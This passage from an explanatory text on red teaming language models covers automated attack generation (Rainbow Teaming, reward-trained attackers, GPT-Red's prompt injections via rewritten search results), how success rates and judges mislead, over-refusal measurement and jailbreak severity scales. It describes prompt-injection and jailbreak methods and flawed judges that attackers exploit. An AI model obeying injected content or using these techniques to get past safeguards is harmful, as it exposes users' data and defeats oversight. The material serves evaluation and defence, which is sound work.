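At each step, the program takes a prompt from one cell and picks a different cell to improve, preferably one with a weak prompt. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. In a grid for the shop assistant, a role-play prompt about refunds might become a misspelled prompt about discounts. The target answers the new prompt, and the judge compares this answer with the one the cell's existing prompt drew. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the worse answer.

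Moving prompts between cells improved the results. Against Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B, the method did better than a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against that model and the newer Llama 3-Instruct 8B. Both models therefore had a weakness in almost every cell. But the figure counts only the prompts kept after a long search, and the success rate per attempt could be far lower. The grid also leaves out any risk that nobody thought to list.

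In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the list of goals and, for each goal, the criterion for a yes-or-no question that the judge could answer. If the goal was to make the target urge people to exercise every day, the judge only had to check whether the answer did so. Goal-specific criteria are particularly useful for prompt injection, where no general classifier can recognise a success because the same answer may be right for one user and a sign of hijacking for another.

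OpenAI's attacker model then made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward if it changed its style between them. The researchers multiplied the rewards instead of adding them, so that the attacker couldn't make up for a failed attack by being original. They also penalised long prompts, since padding a prompt with arbitrary text made it look more novel. The attacker had no refusal training, because that training might have made it refuse to red-team at all.

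The table shows the results that Beutel and colleagues obtained with jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. A higher diversity score means more varied prompts.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 |
| Generated goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 |
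| Generated goals, trained on several attempts with a style reward | 79% | 0.14 |

The attacks mostly failed to achieve their generated goals. When the researchers checked whether the target had done the specific thing in the goal, success fell to 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on several. Half of the success reward came from OpenAI's general moderation classifier, and any unsafe text was evidently easier to elicit than the text the goal called for. In the prompt-injection test, the yes-or-no question was the only measure of success, so attackers could not earn the success reward with unrelated unsafe text. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time on that test, which is better evidence that the method works.

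### Personas, repeated attacks and self-play

Human testers with different backgrounds find different faults, so Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, gave the attacker personas to play. They added the personas to RainbowPlus, a method related to Rainbow Teaming, and used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. The attack success rate rose from 11% to 28% when the attacker played a historical revisionist, but only to 13% when it played a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother. The historical revisionist's prompts were also less varied than those written without a persona. When the program generated its own personas of ordinary users, the success rate was 15% and the prompts were the most varied.

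Personas seem to be an easy way to vary prompts, but they are a poor substitute for testers from the groups they imitate. GPT-4o wrote what it predicted a yoga instructor would type, then classified the answer as harmful or not. A real instructor might have typed something else and judged the answer differently.

Most studies try each attack once, even though a model's answers vary. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) repeated each of 384 attacks 50 times against an application that ran on GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group worked much more often. The researchers then showed a model pairs of attacks that were similar in meaning but had very different success rates, and the model wrote extra instructions for the attacker. These instructions improved the attacker more than instructions based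 on single attempts did, presumably because a single success may be luck.

An attacker model trained to provoke insults may be useless for finding data leaks. To address this, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write attacks for new goals described in plain language. The researchers tested it against only three models and only in English.

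OpenAI has since built a general attacker on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model that learns to attack by self-play, in which the attacker and its targets train against each other. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. In a typical round, the target is working on a task such as a web search, and the attacker can rewrite a single search result. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the target leak simulated private data.

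GPT-Red can try drafts of an attack on the target and see the results before submitting one. In an earlier test with another attacker, this worked better than the same number of independent attempts. Automatic checks reject any attack that a real attacker couldn't carry out, such as one that changes how the search tool works, and GPT-Red earns no reward for it. Otherwise, GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't earn the reward by ignoring everything it reads. As the targets improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI trained it against several targets so that it wouldn't just learn the quirks of one.

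Wallace and colleagues say training GPT-Red used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. In one attack, it wrote a false search result that looked like the target's own reasoning, and the target treated it as its own and sent out simulated user data. GPT-Red also hijacked a real vending machine run by an AI system.

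OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red itself in training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red is therefore a weak test of GPT-5.6, because a model should resist the attacker it trained against. Attackers not used in its training are a better test. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 did well on a broad range of tests but say the problem is far from solved.

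### How a flawed judge misleads the search

A judge's mistakes do more damage in a search than in a fixed test, because the search rewards the attacker for finding them. Suppose the shop's judge only looks for the word "refund". It would count "I can't promise you a refund" as a success, so the attacker would soon learn to ask questions that draw this correct answer. The judge would give "You'll have your money back by Friday" a score of 0, so training would steer the attacker away from the failure the shop wanted to find. A person who reads the results can throw out the false alarms, but is unlikely to see the failures the judge missed.

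Something similar seems to have happened when Hong and colleagues attacked Llama 2-chat 7B. Meta had found no toxic replies when it tested the model with a fixed set of prompts. The curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier scored as toxic, which the researchers took as a sign that the model's safety training was insufficient. But most of the examples they published are silly. The attacker asked how to tell whether a cat was a good friend, and the model politely replied that cats are not sentient and can't be friends with humans. The classifier gave that reply a 99% probability of being toxic, and gave 67% to a confused answer about how many dogs there can be in a litter.

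The classifier was trained on subtle hate speech, so it may have reacted to claims that some group is "not capable" of something. Whatever the cause, these examples reveal more about the judge than about Llama 2. Beutel and colleagues warn of this problem, in which an attacker gets credit for finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target.

One remedy, used in Rainbow Teaming, is to have the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one, partly because language models agree with people more often on comparisons. Samvelyan and colleagues also measured the final success rate with two other judges that weren't used in the search. On a sample of 100 prompts and answers, one of these judges, GPT-4, agreed with people 81% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (83%). This is reassuring, but such a small sample could easily miss a rare blind spot that thousands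 of search steps would find.

Checking by hand is slower but more convincing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all of their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring. But this isn't always possible. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* relied on automatic judges because only specialists could have decided whether some of the answers were harmful. A developer in this position could at least have a specialist read a random sample, including answers that the judge passed as harmless.

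### People and machines compared

Automated attacks can be cheap. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tested AI agents that run on the OpenClaw software, spent at most $0.10 on average to generate each successful attack. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 cost roughly $4 to $5.50 per success, judging by their pay and the success rate they reported. The targets were completely different and neither figure includes the researchers' time, but the gap is large enough to suggest that automation lowers the cost.

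Some automated methods, though, need a lot of computation. GCG, a well-known attack that uses the target's internal parameters, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), according to Nasr and colleagues. GPT-Red needed a training run that few organisations could afford. A developer with a small budget would do better to start with an existing model and good instructions.

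Studies comparing human and automated red teaming differ on which finds more failures. Perez and colleagues compared their attackers' questions with ones that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. Reinforcement learning with a stronger drift penalty produced questions about as effective and varied as the human ones. Hong and colleagues asked 16 people to spend five minutes each trying to provoke Llama 2, and none got an answer that the classifier scored above 50%. They saw this as a strength of automation, but it is weak evidence because the people were trying to get something toxic and probably didn't think to ask about harmless subjects such as cats.

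Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave their red-teaming program and human experts the same number of queries against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities and the experts found 12. An equal query limit is fairly generous to people, because a program can normally send far more queries in the same time. However, the study covers only one model, and the researchers chose the categories and counted the results themselves.

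People did better than automated methods in work that Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025. The researchers attacked 12 published defences with automated methods and also held a competition with over 500 participants. People succeeded in every scenario of the competition. Automated search beat two of the same defences more than 95% of the time, but the researchers still considered people the most effective attackers. They wrote that experts routinely outperform automated methods through creative trial and error.

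Less than a year later, Wallace and colleagues reported the opposite. Their scenarios came from a late-2025 prompt-injection competition and differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it first, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans did. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own model, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even so, it is the best evidence so far that a machine can beat skilled people when someone has already specified the goal.

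People and models find different kinds of failures, which a count of successes doesn't show. In DeepMind's experiment, 36% of the questions from human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. The people tended to provoke the chatbot, while the attacker model more often produced innocent questions that drew an offensive reply. Of the 100 phrases most likely to appear in offensive replies, 37 were missing from the human dataset.

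Automation covers a known list of risks more thoroughly than people can. *AutoRedClaw* kept finding new combinations of risk and strategy as it generated more attacks. GPT-Red's imitation of the target's reasoning suggests that a machine can invent new techniques. But automation is much less likely to discover a new kind of harm, because a person has to write the goal and the judge first. For example, a judge that only checked whether the words broke a rule would have missed the voice imitation that OpenAI's human testers noticed in GPT-4o.

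Automated attacks are also easier to reproduce. A program can send an old prompt to a new model 50 times, whereas a human tester would struggle to repeat a long conversation even once. Rerunning the search for attacks gives less consistent results. When Beutel and colleagues trained three attackers with curiosity rewards, the average success rate was 69% with an error bar of 42 percentage points, a sign that the runs differed widely. To find out whether a new model is safer, a developer should therefore replay the old attacks and also run several new searches, because the new model may have been trained on the old attacks.

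## When does an attack count as a success, and how serious is it?

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. If a red team sends a shop's chatbot 200 attacks and the judge finds a forbidden promise of a refund in 30 of the answers, the rate is 15%. Developers quote such rates to show that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers to show that a new attack works better than older ones. But the rate also depends on the judge, which requests the red team chose and how many tries it allowed for each.

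Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies usually count successful goals rather than successful attempts. A goal is a forbidden request, such as help with a phishing website. A study may try 50 versions of the request and record a success if any one of them works. Suppose the 200 attacks on the shop's chatbot were ten tries at each of 20 goals. The 30 successes could all fall on three goals or be spread across all 20, so a rate that counts goals could be anything from 15% to 100%.

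### One try or a hundred

If each try has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success. For a chance p per try and k tries, the formula is:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A developer could truthfully report 1% for this model, and a critic 63%. The 1% is closer to what happens to a user who asks once, but the 63% matters more for information that only has to leak once.

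Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues devised Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings a model uses to choose its next word. They reported that it succeeded 89% of the time against Llama 2 13B-chat, a Meta model from 2023, compared with 31% for GCG, the attack that works from a model's internal parameters. But Generation Exploitation drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one answer per request. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it produces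 before its final one.

They also repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 100 harmful requests and 49 answers per request at each randomness setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness. More randomness reduced the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to a small one, which was often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

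An average success rate doesn't show how many requests will succeed with repeated tries. Suppose two models each have an average rate of 1% over 100 requests. If every request has a 1% chance of working against the first model on each try, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will succeed on about 63 of them. If one request always works against the second model and the other 99 never do, the same number of tries will succeed on only that one request.

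Repetition can also make an elaborate jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but tried the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to Llama 2 7B-chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its responses set very high, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone proposing a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

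More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless answers to one request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. A study with many tries per request therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a study with one try per request.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attacks, drawn at random from the kinds it worries about, and none works. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of failed attacks gives approximately this limit, so 3,000 failures would lower it to about 0.1%.

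This calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, that no try affects the next, and that the tries are a random sample of the attacks that matter. An adaptive attacker breaks these assumptions. After a refusal, the attacker changes whatever seems to have caused it, so the next try depends on the last one and may be more likely to succeed. The attacker also looks for the weakest point, which a random sample might easily miss. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it, so the success rate may jump from 1% to nearly 100%.

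A July 2026 test shows how large the difference between random and expert-guided attacks can be. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes the test. FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk, such as biological weapons. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert-guided ones were universal jailbreaks. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. A tester who ran only the random attacks on Grok would have estimated a success rate of about 6%, while the expert-guided attacks succeeded about 77% of the time.

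Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For the 1,000 random attacks, the shortcut gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the success rate of combinations drawn the same way. The 500 expert-guided failures don't support a similar limit, because they weren't a random sample of what experts might try.

Successes in human competitions are also spread very unevenly among participants. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, reports figures for its November 2026 competition. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model's safeguards. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The average participant sent over 1,200, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) ever succeeded. Many probably sent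 a few messages and left, while a smaller number of skilled or persistent people produced most of the 157,308 successes.

The same tracker also shows how much a success rate depends on whether it counts single attempts or a series of them. In the competition, 11.4% of attempts broke Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections compromised the same model 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The tests differed, but much of the gap could come from the number of tries, because an 11.4% chance of success per try gives an 84% chance of at least one success in 15 independent tries.

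### Harmless requests in a harmful set

A successful attack doesn't show that a model is unsafe if the request was harmless. Chu and colleagues based their 160 test requests on the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten requests for each of 16 forbidden categories. Between 31% and 52% of the requests worked on the first try without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one in the adult-content category that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

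Chu and colleagues had also noted that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibited political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The test still counted answers to those two as failures by the model.

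A developer can avoid this by having someone who knows the policy check every request before the test. This is tedious for thousands of requests but quick for 160.

### Eight judges and the same answers

Researchers often adopt a judge without defining harm themselves. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model used as the judge.

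To find out whether this changes results, the researchers gave eight judges the same answers from two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One judge looked for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. Three were classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. The first author also labelled the 1,040 answers that the two models gave under the GCG attack.

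The attack succeeded on 4.2% of Llama-2's answers and 5.0% of Llama-3's according to the human labels, a difference that chance could easily explain. The eight judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight rejected 918 of the answers and accepted ten. They disagreed on the other 112, including 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled as successes.

Two of the classifiers ranked the models in opposite orders, so a paper's choice of classifier could have changed which model it called safer. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave success rates of 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3. The classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for red-teaming methods, gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, although this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The OpenAI classifier received only the answers, and it flagged many refusals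 because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 labelled successes, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

Some of the disagreements were about what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story in which pirates demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and a GPT-4o judge with written criteria treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish doing what was asked from producing something that could cause harm. In their guideline for human evaluation, the weight given to each depended on the topic. For weapons or hacking, a set of steps counted as a success even if it wouldn't work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do damage.

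Even with the same judge, the attack success rate depends on the cutoff. One GPT-4o judge scored harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counted as a success, but 1.3% if only a 5 counted, as in some of the papers.

One weakness of the experiment is that a single person supplied all the human labels. Someone else might have found the pirates harmful or spotted a false claim that this person missed, so the labels can't establish which judge was right. But the disagreement between the judges doesn't depend on the labels. All eight judges also rated a second attack, which disables refusal by editing the model itself, as more effective than GCG by between 58 and 91 percentage points. A reader can therefore usually trust a very large difference even when the judge is imperfect, but should be suspicious of a difference of a few points.

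### When can two rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison sound. The first, "conceptual coherence", requires the two rates to estimate comparable quantities, which rules out comparing a rate based on one try with a rate based on 392. The second, "measurement validity", requires each rate to measure what the researchers claim it measures. A rate fails this condition if the requests are innocent or the judge is poor. A larger sample doesn't help with either condition, because it only reduces random error.

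Using the same judge on both models is not enough either. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. With one try per request, the rate the judge will report on average is:

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels about 80% of the answers from each correctly. But the attack success rate based on the judge's labels is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of the successes and wrongly flagged 16% of the failures on the first system, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

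In an earlier study, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for harmful behavior, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Judges' errors can also depend on the attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a request, which can make the target ramble, and common judges sometimes count the rambling as a success.

A developer can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers from each model, then using the labels to estimate t and f for that model. Subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by t minus f gives the true rate, which in the example is 50% for both systems. The correction depends on accurate labels, and a small sample makes it unreliable, especially when successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance for each model and, where relevant, each jailbreak, which few studies do.

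### Why a test should include harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses every request is useless, but on a test made up only of harmful requests it would get a perfect score, an attack success rate of zero. The FORTRESS benchmark (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs each of its 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, the adversarial prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and the harmless one might ask for an account of the crime's history.

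Experienced red teamers wrote the adversarial prompts, which cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, and criminal and financial activities. Each prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the tested model's answer contains particular dangerous information. Three language models decide each question by majority vote. An answer that gets a "yes" on three of six questions has a risk score of 50, and a model's overall score is the average across all the prompts. A fourth language model checks how many of the harmless prompts the tested model refused.

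The risk score combines how often a model gives dangerous information with how much it gives, so it is not an attack success rate. A model with a score of 50 might have given half of the dangerous information every time, or all of it half the time, and the second is probably worse. But the separate questions at least let readers see what the judges were looking for.

The table shows selected results from *Fortress*, Scale AI's public ranking for its own benchmark. Lower is better in both columns.

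| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But they do show that a model can be safer without being less useful. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused about seven times as many harmless prompts as Claude 4 Opus and still had the higher risk score.

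Scale AI shows both scores but ranks models by risk alone, so a chatbot that refused everything would come first despite its 100% refusal rate. Anyone choosing a model has to compare both scores and decide how many refusals to accept for a lower risk. The ranking may also be biased, because one of the three judges was o3, which appears near the top of the table, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own answers. Requiring a majority of the judges to agree limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

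### How serious is a jailbreak?

A success rate counts a working cyberattack and a tasteless joke equally if the judge flags both. Computer security has long had severity scores for software flaws, so that companies know which to fix first. In July 2026, when Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back after a suspension, it proposed something similar for jailbreaks that get a model to give forbidden help with cyberattacks.

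Its draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with CJS standing for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It gets the highest score if the output is as good as an expert's, or makes experts much faster, and misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out what works.
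- Breadth is how many different tasks or targets the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability gets zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work gets zero.

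The first and third scores are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could give an expert hacker powerful help but take so much fiddling with prompts that few hackers would get it to work.

Raters add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

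Anthropic's best example is Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a huge number of programs used. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, attackers would have gained a great deal, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that led a model to the same finding would have a capability gain of zero and a rating of CJS-0.

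### The industry's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks. The Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

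The framework also covers cyber jailbreaks and uses nearly the same four factors, now called capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It groups the first two as severity and the last two as likelihood. This grouping is an improvement because a developer might respond differently to a severe jailbreak that few people could find and a milder one that anyone could look up. Each factor is scored from 0 to 3, and the scores produce a rating from low to critical.

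A more important change is in how capability gain affects the score. Anthropic's draft adds any gain above zero to the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds little to existing tools could still rate higher on the scale by being broad, easy to use and public. The Forum uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores, which should prevent this.

The criterion for the highest capability-gain score has also changed. In Anthropic's draft, the output must reach the level of a human expert or greatly speed one up. In the Forum's version, the jailbroken model must attack about as well as it would with no safeguards. A developer can test this more easily by running the same tasks on a version of the model without safeguards. But a weak model with no safeguards may be no better than free hacking tools, so a jailbreak that unlocked it completely would seem to deserve both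 a 3 and a 0. Presumably the 0 applies, because the Forum's scale is only meant for jailbreaks that beat the alternatives, but the final version should make this explicit.

The Forum also defines breadth more exactly, giving a jailbreak a 3 for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. For ease of deployment, a jailbreak gets a 0 if a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout and a 3 if a novice can launch an automated attack with little effort. These definitions should help two companies give the same jailbreak the same rating, but neither scale will be of much use as a common standard until someone has checked how often independent raters agree.

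Neither scale covers a chatbot that insults customers, gives dangerous advice to someone in distress or helps with a biological weapon. The Forum points out that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and it expects developers to handle such cases through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

### A baseline that moves

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so its rating can fall without anyone fixing it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market or get help from less protected models, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it works better than those options.

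This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but each rating needs a date and a list of the tools the raters used for comparison. A company should also rate its unfixed jailbreaks again when new tools or models appear. If its average rating fell between 2026 and 2028, that wouldn't show the company had become safer, since the rating may have fallen only because outside tools improved.

One company's weak safeguards can lower the ratings of jailbreaks for other companies' models. In July 2026, FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58. If Grok could do a particular hacking task, a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to do the same task would give attackers very little extra help and might deserve a 0. That rating would be correct, but the world would be more dangerous than it was when neither model would help. The scales measure what one jailbreak adds, so someone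 else has to track what attackers can do in total.

### Is red teaming security theater?

Feffer and colleagues argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that offering red teaming as a remedy for every risk of AI comes close to security theater, a display of protection that does little to protect anyone. Red-teaming methods vary so much that a company can choose an easy version, find few problems and present the result as proof of safety.

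A red team can easily make a model look safer than it is by allowing only one try per request, using attacks the model has already seen in training, or choosing a judge that misses whole kinds of harm. None of this requires lying, and a reader who sees only a low attack success rate can't tell whether it was done. It is fair to raise this criticism against a company that says it has red-teamed its model but gives no details.

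It is much weaker against a test whose organisers state what they did. FAR.AI gave the number of attacks, how it built them, the areas of risk, the threshold for a success and the cost. It also ran the same attacks on four companies' models, and two of them did badly. Its post about the test, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, notes that AI companies had until then described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Each new model can improve on the last and still be the easiest on the market to break.

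FAR.AI's results show that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable to publicly documented techniques, which worked far less well on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't show that the latter two models are secure. FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for either at more than $14,200, but that figure applies to its own search method, and someone with a new technique might spend much less. FAR.AI also describes its standard as a minimum that a secure model would have to exceed.

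Readers can also learn from a stated scope what nobody tested. FAR.AI looked at weapons and cyberattacks, so its ranking doesn't show which model is best for a school. Feffer and colleagues' objection still applies to anyone who uses the ranking to make that choice, however careful the original test was. It applies equally to a developer whose only evidence is that 50 experts spent six months on a model, because readers still don't know what the experts tried or what they would have counted as a failure.

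## How does a content filter decide what to block?

A content filter can score a text and compare the score with a blocking threshold in a fraction of a second. The result depends on decisions people made beforehand about what the rules cover and how readily the filter should block text.

### From a policy to a score

Suppose the company with the television chatbot wants a filter for its no-spoilers policy. "No spoilers" leaves too many cases open, so staff divide the policy into categories such as deaths, endings and secret identities, and write down what is allowed, such as cast lists and broadcast dates. They then collect requests and answers and label each one with the categories it falls under, if any. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its scores roughly match the labels. The classifier can then score new text, giving perhaps 0.93 to "Does the detective survive?" and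 0.04 to "Who plays the detective?"

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier this way. Its main categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some subcategories separated degrees of severity, so a call to kill the members of a group ranked as more severe than a claim that they are dishonest. Others marked what was allowed, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted for commentary. These distinctions helped labellers agree with each other, but they didn't solve the problem of context, because "I will kill you" counted as violence even though it could be a line from a novel.

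Harmful examples were also hard to find. Only 0.04% of the prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. OpenAI therefore used the current classifier to help choose what people should label next. It combined random prompts with prompts that scored high and prompts that scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This found up to 22 times more harmful examples in the rare categories. Where examples were still scarce, OpenAI used GPT-3 to write some.

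A classifier can learn any pattern that separates the labelled examples, including a wrong one. An earlier version of OpenAI's classifier gave the phrase "black women" a high score for hate. OpenAI added 69,000 examples built from templates that applied the same insult either to a group of people, which was hateful, or to an object such as a blanket, which was harmless. This raised the classifier's average score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Markov and colleagues say the bias shrank but didn't disappear.

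### From a score to an action

The company can choose a different action for each range of scores. The television chatbot might answer normally when the score is below 0.3, answer but log the exchange for review between 0.3 and 0.7, and refuse above 0.7.

Another option is to send the request to a weaker model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, sending flagged requests to one of its Opus models. The user still gets an answer, so wrongly flagging a request does less harm than it would if the request were refused. But rerouting only helps when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. It would be useless against spoilers, because the weaker model could probably reveal the plot too.

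The developer also has to decide whether to tell users when the filter intervenes. Hiding an intervention gives attackers less to learn from, but an innocent user who gets a worse answer then has no reason to report a mistake. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic limited the model's help with developing frontier language models and didn't tell users when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). It later apologised, made the limits visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

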